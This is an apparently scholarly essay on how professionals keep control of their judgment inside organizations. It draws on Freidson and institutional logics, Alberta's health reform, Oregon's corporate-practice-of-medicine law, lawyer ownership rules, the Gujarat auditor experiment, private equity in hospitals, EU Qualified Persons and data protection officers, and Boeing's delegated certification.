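Adler and Kwon treat community, rather than Freidson's occupational control, as the third logic. In their account, people can coordinate their work through authority in a hierarchy, price in a market, or trust in a community. Professional work relies mainly on trust, both among colleagues and between professionals and clients. Markets are flexible, but they handle written knowledge badly because other people can use it without paying for it. Hierarchies give more control but are poorly suited to know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Communities are good at creating and spreading both kinds of knowledge, but their main weakness is that they become insular.

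Real organizations use all three principles at once. In a group medical practice, colleagues may make the main decisions together, earn according to what they bill, and accept some direction on who does what. Occupations differ in how much they rely on each principle. Adler and Kwon cite the British sociologist Michael Reed, who found that doctors, architects and lawyers coordinate mainly as colleagues, salaried engineers and technicians mainly through hierarchy, and consultants and other experts for hire mainly through markets. The last two groups have had more difficulty claiming professional status.

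Their chapter cites an estimate that theory informs only 10% to 20% of a typical physician's decisions about diagnosis and treatment, while practical experience informs far more. Freidson distinguished professions from crafts by the abstract theory that students learn away from the job. If the estimate is roughly right, doctors continue to learn much of their judgment at work and from one another. A university cannot protect that part of their training from an employer who decides which colleagues work together and whether they have time to talk.

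Specialization makes this dependence stronger. The number of American medical specialties tripled after the mid-1960s, and California licensed more than 40 health occupations in the 1990s, up from 16 in 1969. A doctor now relies on many people whose work she cannot judge. In a 2008 article, Adler, Kwon and Charles Heckscher argued that a new form of community, which they called collaborative, was emerging in response. Its members work across occupations and answer to one another for the result, whereas practitioners in older professional communities handled their cases alone.

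This is an attractive description of a good hospital team, and it corrects the impression in Freidson's model that professional control is mostly a matter of keeping people out. But it doesn't fully explain how such control survives. A manager can break up a team whose members trust each other by changing the rota, and collaboration across occupations may weaken the exclusive jurisdiction that makes a refusal hard to get around. Trust may make professional work good, but to last it needs conditions that keep managers at a distance and limit competition. Adler and Kwon partly allow for this when they say that professional values depend on those conditions.

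### Logics as shared beliefs

Much recent research on professionals in organizations uses the word "logic" in a different sense from Freidson's. Roger Friedland and Robert Alford introduced this sense in 1991, arguing that each major institution of Western society, such as the market, the state or the family, has its own central logic, a set of practices and symbols from which people learn what to do and why it makes sense. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio developed the idea into a method for studying organizations. Thornton's later list of institutions included the professions alongside the market, the corporation, the state, the family and religion.

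In a 1999 study of American college publishing, Thornton and Ocasio showed that companies changed how they chose their chief executives as the industry moved from a professional logic, centered on editors and their reputations, to a market logic. W. Richard Scott and colleagues described a comparable change in the health care system of the San Francisco Bay area. According to Reay, Goodrick and Hinings, Scott's team found that doctors' expertise had once guided decisions about appropriate care, and that a managerial logic later challenged it.

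The two approaches are easy to confuse because both use ideal types and draw on Max Weber. Freidson classified arrangements by who controls the work, while the institutional approach classifies the beliefs and practices that people treat as legitimate, including their beliefs about control. *Institutional inconsistencies and professionals' hidden institutional work in Russian pandemic-affected healthcare* describes the usual versions of these logics in health care. The professional logic emphasizes expert knowledge, quality and self-government, the managerial logic includes control by managers but also equal access to services, and the market logic includes cost-efficiency and customers' preferences. A doctor can care a great deal about equal access without wanting a manager to run her clinic, so the elements of an institutional logic can be separated in ways that Freidson's categories cannot.

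The two approaches can also lead to different conclusions about the same hospital. Suppose every doctor believes that patients come first and talks to colleagues that way, but the manager may overrule any of them. A researcher who studies beliefs would find a strong professional logic, while Freidson would find bureaucratic control by a tolerant manager. If the doctors instead had full authority but decided everything by price, the researcher would find a weak professional logic and Freidson would find professional control.

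The institutional approach is better at explaining why people with authority sometimes do not use it, and why a formal reorganization may change little on the ward. Researchers can also use it to identify divisions that Freidson's single professional logic conceals. Mary Dunn and Candace Jones, for instance, traced separate logics of care and science through a century of American medical education. But researchers can always find another logic, and the standard descriptions may not fit the place they are studying. Earlier work had defined the medical professional logic by the quality of care, but *How do hospital goals resonate with leaders, clinicians, managers* (2026) found that in its hospital setting this logic was more about staff roles and responsibilities. The paper suggests that the logics there may have represented people's aspirations more than what they did.

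### Doctors and health authorities in Alberta

The best-known study of the two sides having to work together is set in the Canadian province of Alberta. In 1994 its government introduced legislation to reorganize health care as part of a program of spending cuts. Seventeen regional health authorities, with separate provincial bodies for mental health and cancer, replaced more than 200 hospital boards, public health boards and other organizations. The government wanted a more businesslike system in which the new boards would identify what their customers needed, while doctors thought of health care as a relationship between doctor and patient.

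Reay (2000), in *The Reorganization of Health Care in Alberta*, followed the reform from 1988 to 1999 through public records, including government documents, news releases and newspaper articles. She chose a long period because change across so many connected organizations takes years. She compared changes in the system's structure with changes in how the people in it thought. The government altered the structure fairly quickly, but she found very little evidence that doctors' thinking had changed in support of the reform.

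She also interviewed people involved in a proposal by the provincial medical association to change how doctors were paid, rewarding them for keeping patients healthy with as few treatments as possible. Doctors could also have hired other health practitioners to provide some of the care. The doctors and the government said they supported the idea and discussed it for four years, but by 1999 not even a pilot project had started. Reay related such outcomes to how each side saw itself, how much power it thought it had, and how the two sides dealt with each other.

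Reay and C. R. Hinings, who had supervised the thesis, continued the work in articles of 2005 and 2009. The first described an "uneasy truce" in which the businesslike logic had official backing but could not displace the professional one. The second asked how people guided by such different beliefs managed to run a health system together for years, and identified four devices:

- The health authorities separated medical decisions from their other decisions and left the medical ones to doctors.
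- Managers asked doctors informally for their views before making decisions of their own.
- Doctors and health authorities joined forces against the provincial government when they both objected to what it was doing.
- They tried out new ways of providing care together at experimental sites, without first agreeing on the whole system.

None of these devices required either side to adopt the other's beliefs. Doctors and managers kept their separate identities, and cooperation in some ways strengthened both. Looking back on the study, Reay, Goodrick and Hinings explain that doctors kept control over some aspects of health care while managers controlled system-level issues. Because the two sides had roughly equal power, changes succeeded only when both expected to benefit.

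So doctors kept control over diagnosis and treatment, but the authority decided which services existed and where, which limited what any treatment decision could achieve. Doctors had influence over those questions through informal consultation, but they had no right to be heard and depended on managers continuing to ask.

Lewandowski and Sułkowski (2018), in *New Public Management and Hybridity in Healthcare*, reinterpreted the case and disputed that only two logics were at work. They argued that doctors upheld professional principles in public and managers publicly conformed to the government's principles, but that both modified these principles in their daily work behind the scenes, which left room for compromise. In their view, the result was a growing number of unnecessary medical services, which prevented the savings that the reform was meant to bring. This claim is plausible but not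 well established, because they relied on the case as the two articles describe it, and those articles deal with relations between doctors and managers rather than with which treatments patients needed. It is still a useful warning that a compromise between doctors and managers can suit both groups at the expense of whoever pays.

Alberta's doctors were also well placed to resist managers' control. The health authorities ran the hospitals, but the province paid most doctors directly, with a fee for each treatment. A hospital manager who disliked their decisions could not cut their pay, and their association negotiated directly with the government. The study shows that professional judgment can survive inside a large organization that does not employ the professionals, but it is weaker evidence about professionals who are salaried employees.

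### Support from outside the employer

Sweden comes closer to that test, since most of its doctors are salaried employees of public authorities. *Managers' perceptions of the manager role in relation to physicians* reports interviews with the chief executives of Swedish health care organizations. The executives described physicians as people with high status and expertise who lacked knowledge of the system and "can do what they want". Besides ordinary management, the executives used methods reserved for physicians. They kept physicians organizationally separate, nagged and argued with them, offered them compensations, or relied on their sense of the physician's role. The executives may exaggerate how ungovernable their doctors are to excuse themselves, but their resort to nagging suggests that they could not simply give orders.

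*Re-thinking barriers to organizational change in public hospitals* suggests why paying physicians a salary gives managers so little leverage over them. Two of the rewards that matter to physicians are the respect of their peers and publication in scientific journals, and hospital managers control neither. Managers therefore have to resort to threatening to cut funding or space. A doctor who gives in may keep her laboratory but lose the respect of her peers, who work in other hospitals and universities where the manager has no authority.

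Support for professional control varies by place and time. Reynolds and Jennings (2025), in a handout for a primary care forum in Edmonton, cite research on Swedish physicians during the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that managers tightened their control in some regions while clinicians in others regained the freedom to make rapid decisions. Reynolds and Jennings link this difference to local context, leadership and the trust between clinicians and administrators.

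A conditional version of Freidson's claim fits this evidence better than either the predictions of decline or the idea of a self-contained professional world. An occupation can keep control of its work inside an employer if it has some source of support that the employer does not control. In Alberta this support included a separate source of income and an association that bargained with the government. For a hospital doctor it may be her reputation elsewhere, or a license that lets her take the same job across town. An expert with none of these depends entirely on the employer's goodwill, which may last for years if her advice suits the employer.

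The condition also applies to the professional elite. Orders from other doctors keep control within medicine only if those doctors can safely disagree with the people who appointed them. A medical director whom the board can replace at short notice is in much the same position as the doctor he supervises.

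## Rules on who may own, hire and pay professionals

Some professions have tried to keep commercial interests from controlling who appoints, pays and replaces their members. These rules are a form of shielding, which stops people from overriding or punishing a professional judgment for commercial or managerial reasons. A law can also shield a judgment by giving the professional a veto, such as the right to withhold a signature. Rules on ownership, hiring and pay act earlier, by denying power over the professional to people who would apply such pressure.

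### Doctors as owners

Most American states restrict the "corporate practice of medicine", in which a business owns a medical practice or employs its doctors. According to Health Law Advisor (2025), Oregon's restriction goes back to a 1947 case in which the state supreme court barred corporations from owning practices, employing physicians or practicing medicine themselves. If only doctors can own a practice, anyone who can dismiss a doctor for ordering too many tests is also a doctor, who learned the same standards and could lose their own license.

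The restriction on who may own a medical practice has large exceptions. Oregon requires doctors to hold the majority interest in a corporation formed to practice medicine, but it exempts hospitals and certain rural clinics, according to a summary by the Oregon Legislature. The rule therefore does little for a doctor employed by a hospital.

Investors also found a way to run practices they could not own. A doctor owns the practice on paper, and the practice signs a contract with a management services organization, a company that investors may own. The company supplies the payroll, the personnel department, the billing and often the software. Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls this the "friendly physician" model. The owner is typically a physician with some relationship to the management company, according to another firm's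 briefing, Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes*. The contract is exclusive and long-term, and if it also lets the company decide who may buy the doctor's shares, the company can replace an owner who stops cooperating.

A company can change what a doctor prescribes by setting how many patients she sees in an hour, without telling her which drug to prescribe.

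Oregon acted against this model in 2025. Henry (2026), in *Behind Oregon’s first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine*, describes a lawmaker who wanted to know why private equity firms were buying up clinics in a state that had required doctors to control them for nearly 80 years. As introduced, Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) barred a management company and its staff from owning shares in a practice that the company manages, or from working for it. It also denied the company the final say over a list of decisions that affect care:

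- hiring, dismissing, scheduling and paying the clinicians
- staffing levels, and how long a clinician may spend with a patient
- diagnostic codes and clinical standards
- prices, billing policy and contracts with insurers

The company could still advise on all of these. The bill thus treated staffing and appointment times as part of medical judgment, which a narrower rule against interfering with treatment would not have covered. It also made the medical director harder to replace, since generally only a majority of the physician shareholders could remove a physician from the practice's board, except for misconduct such as fraud or a breach of duty. But the bill let insurers keep setting their payment terms, so an insurer could still stop paying after a patient's fifth day in hospital.

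The enacted law takes effect in stages. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025) says it applies from January 1, 2026 to arrangements created after the law passed, and from January 1, 2029 to those that already existed. Arnall Golden Gregory's *New Oregon Law Strengthens Prohibition on the Corporate Practice of Medicine* notes that the law also restricts noncompetition agreements. Such agreements weaken a doctor's position because she cannot easily refuse an order and leave if no nearby employer is allowed to hire her.

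### The first test in Eugene

The first major dispute under the law began in February 2026, when PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system, announced that it would not renew its contract with Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group that had staffed emergency departments in Lane County since 1991. According to *How the PeaceHealth physician dispute became a national test for corporate medicine* (Becker's ASC), PeaceHealth chose the staffing company ApolloMD for three departments, and the group's clinicians could reapply for jobs under the new arrangement. The group, which had more than 40 doctors and physician assistants (NPR Illinois, 2026), asked a federal court to stop the change.

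ApolloMD denied that it was the kind of company the law was meant to restrict. OPB's *PeaceHealth emergency room deal will test new Oregon law* (2026) reports its representative as saying that no private equity firm owned it, and that its owners were more than 300 of its own clinicians and employees, some of them through holding companies. This defense shows why ownership is a weak measure of professional control. Knowing that doctors in other states own a staffing company does not settle who will decide how many doctors work a Saturday night shift in Eugene. Georgetown Law's *Stapleton et al v PeaceHealth et al* summarizes the plaintiffs' complaint that the plan gave control of medical judgment to physicians without an Oregon license.

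After four days of hearings, PeaceHealth gave up the plan and signed a three-year term sheet with the local group, according to *Oregon Lawsuit Validates State Law Targeting Corporate Control of Medicine* (2026), a press release from the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group that supports the law. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Law Prevails*, a release from lawmakers who also support the law, quotes the judge calling it a "wise and far reaching decision". The parties then agreed to dismiss the case, so it produced no appeals court ruling on how far the law reaches.

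The outcome shows that the law has some force, since a hospital system changed its plans. But the doctors were also defending their own contract against a competitor. Private parties can sue under the law for actual and punitive damages and attorneys' fees (Holland & Knight 2026, a law firm's alert). Established groups will therefore have good reason to sue competitors, whether or not those competitors would have interfered with anyone's judgment. The Eugene doctors also still depend on PeaceHealth, which may prefer a different doctor-owned group when the three years are up.

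### Lawyers and outside money

American lawyers have a similar rule, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, a template that state courts adopt, sometimes with changes. Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4* lists four prohibitions, one of which bars anyone who recommends a lawyer to someone else, or pays the bill, from directing the lawyer's professional judgment. For example, an insurer that pays for a driver's defense may not tell the lawyer to drop a good argument because it would take another week.

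The other prohibitions exclude people who might apply such pressure. Lawyers may not share legal fees with nonlawyers or form partnerships with them to practice law. They also may not practice in a for-profit firm in which a nonlawyer owns an interest, serves as an officer, or can control a lawyer's judgment. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.4 Professional Independence of a Lawyer* does allow a firm to include nonlawyer employees in a pay or retirement plan, even one based partly on profits. A secretary in such a plan has a financial interest in the firm's cases but no power over how the lawyers handle them.

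These rules do not protect a lawyer from her own client, so the ban on outside owners does little for an in-house lawyer, whose client is also her employer.

The rule can also block cheap services for people with small legal problems. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 5.4 Professional Independence of a Lawyer* describes a 2025 opinion about a for-profit referral service for traffic and petty criminal cases. The service charged clients a fixed fee, paid the lawyer part of it, and promised a refund if the client did not "win". The association concluded that an Illinois lawyer would violate the rules by taking clients from the service, even if it lacked these features. A money-back guarantee may well tempt a lawyer to promise too much, but a fixed fee for a speeding ticket does not obviously threaten her independence.

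Some places have relaxed the rule. A 2007 law lets nonlawyers in England and Wales own law firms that hold a special license. Utah began a supervised trial of new kinds of legal business in 2020, and Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 in 2021. The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers, whose members specialize in legal ethics, argued for revising the national rule in its *Report Regarding Proposed Revisions to ABA Model Rule 5.4* (2024). It held that the evidence refutes opponents' concerns and that lawyers can stay independent when nonlawyers are involved.

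Complaints to regulators are an incomplete measure of whether lawyers have lost independence. A surge after a reform would be a bad sign, but a low number is less informative. If an investor-owned firm pushes its lawyers to settle quickly, a client who accepts $20,000 may never learn that her case was worth $35,000, and so have no reason to complain. Defenders of the ban on investor ownership face the same difficulty, since clients of a lawyer-owned firm are no better able to tell whether their lawyer settled early to collect her fee. Finding out whether ownership affects settlements would require comparing similar cases handled by both kinds of firm, with independent lawyers judging the results.

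### The client who pays the auditor

Auditors have a harder problem, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Investors rely on the audit, but an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the contract to one who is less strict.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the hiring of auditors away from the managers of companies listed on American stock exchanges. A committee of the company's board now appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Its members must be independent, so they may not, for example, accept consulting fees from the company. The finance director who prepared the accounts therefore cannot dismiss the auditor for objecting to them. But the company still pays the auditor, and the committee's members are still its directors, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has some reason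 to avoid upsetting them.

Congress considered forcing companies to change auditors periodically but did not adopt the idea. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported it, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The act created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors, and it restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The economists nevertheless wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

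Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, and there is some evidence that payment affects their judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The two agencies may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A stronger test would change how auditors are hired and paid in some places, chosen at random, and not in others.

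### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

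The safeguards did not work. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Gujarat's three-year limit is also relevant to the American debate, because it shows that compulsory rotation is not enough when the next client will also be looking for a lenient auditor.

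The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audit system for those factories in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
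3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the check. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

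Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the factories in the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

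Because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random, the difference is very likely due to the new system. But they introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, though they had some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They had reasons to think the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors to factories at random would achieve little by itself if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

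The result also depends on the kind of work. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a gap between their readings is good evidence of carelessness or fraud. But two surgeons may honestly disagree about whether a patient is fit to go home, and two assessors may honestly disagree about whether an AI system is safe to release. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, they might write down what they expected the second expert to say. Random assignment and payment from a common fund avoid this problem, but alone they don't protect against an auditor who is merely lazy.

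Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar auditors from having other financial ties to the projects they audit. The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. If a factory owner can still commission the audit or pay the auditor directly, the new system will lack much of what the experiment tested.

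### When investors buy hospitals and nursing homes

Nobody has assigned owners to hospitals at random, so the evidence on ownership is weaker. Most of the recent work concerns private equity firms, which buy businesses with investors' money and a lot of debt, and often sell them within three to seven years. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared changes at 51 American hospitals bought by such firms with changes at 259 matched hospitals, from three years before the purchase to three years after. The data covered about 4.8 million stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

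The researchers counted harms patients suffer in hospital that good care can usually prevent. These rose by 25.4% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in large veins, rose by 37.7%, although the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. Surgical infections doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, but there were too few operations for a statistically reliable comparison.

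Deaths in the purchased hospitals fell slightly, but this may not reflect better care. The hospitals were treating somewhat younger and less poor patients than before, and were transferring more patients elsewhere. The difference in deaths had disappeared by thirty days after discharge.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) found a larger effect in nursing homes. Its data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths during short stays and the following 90 days rose by about 2% at the purchased homes. But these homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide any harm.

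To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live. Whether private equity owns the nearest home predicts where a patient will go, but should have little to do with how ill she is. On this basis, the researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11%. All the homes in the study were for-profit, so the estimate compares private equity with other for-profit owners.

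Both studies have limits as evidence about the effects of ownership. Kannan and colleagues warn that private equity firms do not choose hospitals at random and that their findings do not prove causation. Gupta and colleagues use distance to help account for which patients go to which homes, but this does not account for which homes the firms buy. However, deaths had not been rising at the purchased homes before the sale.

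The studies are even weaker evidence about professional independence, because neither separates staffing cuts from a loss of authority by doctors or nurses. Gupta and colleagues found that nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Kannan and colleagues did not measure staffing, but they suggest that cuts may explain part of the harm, because private equity firms have cut staff in other hospitals and infections and falls are sensitive to the number of nurses. A nurse with twelve patients instead of eight may reach one too late to prevent a fall in the bathroom, even if nobody overrules her decisions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find purchases after which clinicians lost authority but staffing stayed the same, or staffing fell but clinicians kept their authority.

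Staffing is arguably a professional judgment, and Oregon's bill treated it as one. A head nurse who could refuse to open an understaffed ward would prevent some of these falls. But the evidence supports giving her that power, or setting a legal minimum for staffing, at least as much as it supports restricting who may own the hospital.

The results also vary by type of care. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and a modest drop in emergency visits among Medicare patients after private equity firms bought primary care practices. Of the three studies, this is the most relevant to the ban on corporate practice, since the ban applies to doctors' practices and generally not to hospitals. But hospital admissions are a crude measure of a doctor's judgment and would not show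 shorter appointments or a referral she decided not to make.

### Prices and access

Economists have long criticized professional monopolies, and a version of their criticism applies to ownership bans. A practice that cannot sell shares to outsiders has to borrow money or raise it from its members, which makes it harder to open new offices, buy expensive equipment or build software that could handle simple cases cheaply. With fewer and smaller competitors, prices stay higher, and people who cannot afford them go without. Gupta and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that restricting private equity purchases of nursing homes would save lives in the short run, but warn that it might discourage people from building new ones.

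Defenders of the bans can reply that outside owners have not obviously made care cheaper or easier to get. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices*, found that spending rose more at 578 dermatology, eye and digestive-disease practices that private equity firms bought than at 2,874 that remained independent. On access, Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, studied 66 hospital purchases and found that the hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12% relative to similar hospitals.

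This reply does not fully answer the economists. Singh and colleagues also found that the purchased practices saw more patients, including new ones, so part of the extra spending may have paid for care that people wanted. A Medicaid patient discouraged by one hospital may give birth at another. Above all, both studies concern private equity, only one kind of outside owner and one with an unusually strong interest in quick returns. They cannot show what would happen to prices if a patients' cooperative or a long-established insurer could own a clinic.

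The bans also do nothing about professionals' own interest in money. A surgeon who owns her practice is protected from investors who might press her to operate more, but she still earns more when she does. Staff who hold shares in their employer are in a similar position.

For work such as auditing, where a third party relies on the result, changing who hires and pays the expert may work better than restricting who owns the firm. Investors could still put money into audit firms, and the firms could still compete on quality. But in Gujarat, the assigned audits cost nearly twice what factories had been paying, although many of the cheaper audits seem to have left out the measurements.

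## Decisions reserved to named professionals inside companies

The law can also shield an expert who stays on the company's payroll by limiting what the company can do about her judgment. It can do this in two ways, together or separately. Some laws create a reserved decision, which has no legal or practical effect until a named, qualified person approves it. Others create a protected post, which means the employer may not tell the person who holds it how to carry out her duties or dismiss her for carrying them out.

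In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify every batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. EU privacy law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on and monitors their use of personal data. In the United States, more than a thousand people at Boeing check the company's own aircraft on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

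| | Qualified Person | Data protection officer | Boeing unit member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The drug maker, from people with the legal qualifications | The organization | Boeing, with the FAA's approval for newer members |
| What needs the signature? | Every batch, before sale | Nothing | Delegated findings on designs, tests and finished aircraft |
| Who may give instructions? | The employer, but it cannot certify a batch itself | Nobody, on the officer's own tasks | The FAA on delegated work, Boeing on the rest |
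| Who may dismiss? | The employer | The organization, but not for doing the job | Boeing |
| Who checks? | Medicines inspectors | The data protection authority | The FAA, and Boeing's own yearly audit |

### The Qualified Person

No batch of a finished medicine can go on sale in Europe until a Qualified Person has certified it, as PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains. Under a 2001 directive, every company with a manufacturing authorization must name at least one such person, who must have the education and experience the directive requires, according to *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?* The company chooses and pays the Qualified Person, but it can't give the job to an unqualified sales director. It can give the job to its owner if he has the qualifications, so the directive allows someone who profits from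 the decision to make it.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of its guide to good manufacturing practice, sets out the Qualified Person's duties and took effect in April 2016. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, she must personally see to a short list of duties. For another 21 responsibilities, other people may do the work and she may rely on the company's quality system, provided she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Because nobody could run every test on every batch herself, she signs based on records kept by other employees, some of whom report to the production manager. The Commission's 2023 proposal to replace the 2001 directive kept the Qualified Person.

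Much of the job is comparing results with a specification. She needs judgment when something goes wrong that the specification did not foresee. The annex lets her certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process, as long as the product still meets its registered specifications and somebody has investigated the departure properly. She has to decide whether the investigation was good enough.

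If a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch of medicine, it cannot be released, and the managing director cannot certify it for her. The EU directive does not forbid the company to dismiss her for refusing, but the company must tell the regulator at once if it replaces her unexpectedly. Her successor will need the same qualifications and will take the same personal risk. According to PharmTech, one person is held individually responsible so that the authorities have someone to turn to quickly when a certified batch causes trouble. EU countries may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings against her begin.

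The professional who certifies a batch of medicine can lose her livelihood for signing a bad one, while her employer loses money if she refuses a good one. She therefore has a personal reason to refuse, which a manager has to overcome. It is hard to establish how well this works, because a refused batch never reaches a pharmacy and outsiders have little chance to count refusals or find out what happened to the people who refused.

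The arrangement is narrower than professional control in Freidson's sense. The state, rather than the occupation, sets the qualifications and inspects the work. The Qualified Person has authority over a single decision and no say over what the company makes or how many people it employs.

### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects an organization's data protection officer but leaves decisions to the organization. Article 38 forbids the organization to tell the officer how to do her job, or to dismiss or penalize her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, but her approval is not required. If a supermarket wants to use loyalty card data to identify pregnant customers and the officer writes that the plan is illegal, the directors can still go ahead. She can consult the data protection authority,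 which can stop the plan and fine the supermarket, but the plan can continue until the authority acts.

Two German disputes tested how far the protection of the post extends. In one, *Leistritz* (CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20), a company had dismissed its data protection officer with ordinary notice, explaining that it was reorganizing and would outsource its legal advice and data protection. German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for good cause, and the lower courts had held that a reorganization did not qualify. The CJEU noted that German law, but not the GDPR itself, required the company to have an officer. It allowed Germany to keep its stricter rule, provided that, in the law firm Wiggin's summary, the rule does not keep in post an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or no longer does the job.

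The two levels of protection differ mainly in who has to prove what. The GDPR alone bars a company from dismissing its data protection officer for doing the job, so a company that wants to remove her will give some other reason, and she has to show that it is a pretext. Under the German rule, the employer has to show that it has a good reason. Outsourcing the post to save money doesn't qualify, although a court might otherwise accept that reason at face value.

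The second dispute, X-FAB Dresden (2023), concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that German employees elect to represent them. According to JD Supra, the company removed him from the data protection post in December 2017 at the request of the state regulator in Thuringia, and again as a precaution when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The company argued that the two roles conflicted, but two German courts sided with him. The EU court again accepted that national law may require just cause even when a dismissal is unrelated to the officer's work, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*. Mondaq interprets the two judgments together as a warning to governments not to protect officers so heavily that it defeats the purpose of the post.

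The court held that a conflict of interest may exist where a data protection officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organization processes personal data, since he would then be checking his own decisions. It left the German courts to determine whether there was a conflict in this case. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled that chairing the works council was typically incompatible with being the data protection officer, because the council decides which personal data to ask the employer for and what to do with the data.

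The result is slightly awkward because this officer had unusually good reasons not to fear management. Members of a German works council have strong protection against dismissal and owe their position to their colleagues' votes. But the rule on conflicts of interest concerns whether the officer has a stake in what he reviews. He did, which made him the wrong person to judge those questions even though he was safe from management.

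### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

American law has let the aviation regulator delegate certification work since the 1920s. The practical case for delegation is strong. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to the travel blog View from the Wing in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. To check everything itself, the FAA would need many more people, and it would have to hire them away from the companies that know the aircraft.

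The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives. A 2005 rule let it authorize a whole organization instead, and Boeing received an authorization in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report by an expert panel that Congress ordered, explains how the system separates two parts of one company. Boeing as a whole holds the authorization, and a unit of designated members inside it approves designs, witnesses tests, inspects aircraft and issues certificates. When doing this work, members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority and ensure that their other duties do not interfere.

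The same engineer in effect works for both her company and the government, though only the company pays her. She may help design a bracket in the morning and decide for the government that afternoon whether another team's bracket complies with the rules.

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that these investigations found employees representing Boeing's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. Boeing paid $12 million in the settlement, and the FAA required a term stating that the two most senior people in the program "will not advocate" for the company. The need for such a term suggests that the company and FAA roles had merged considerably.

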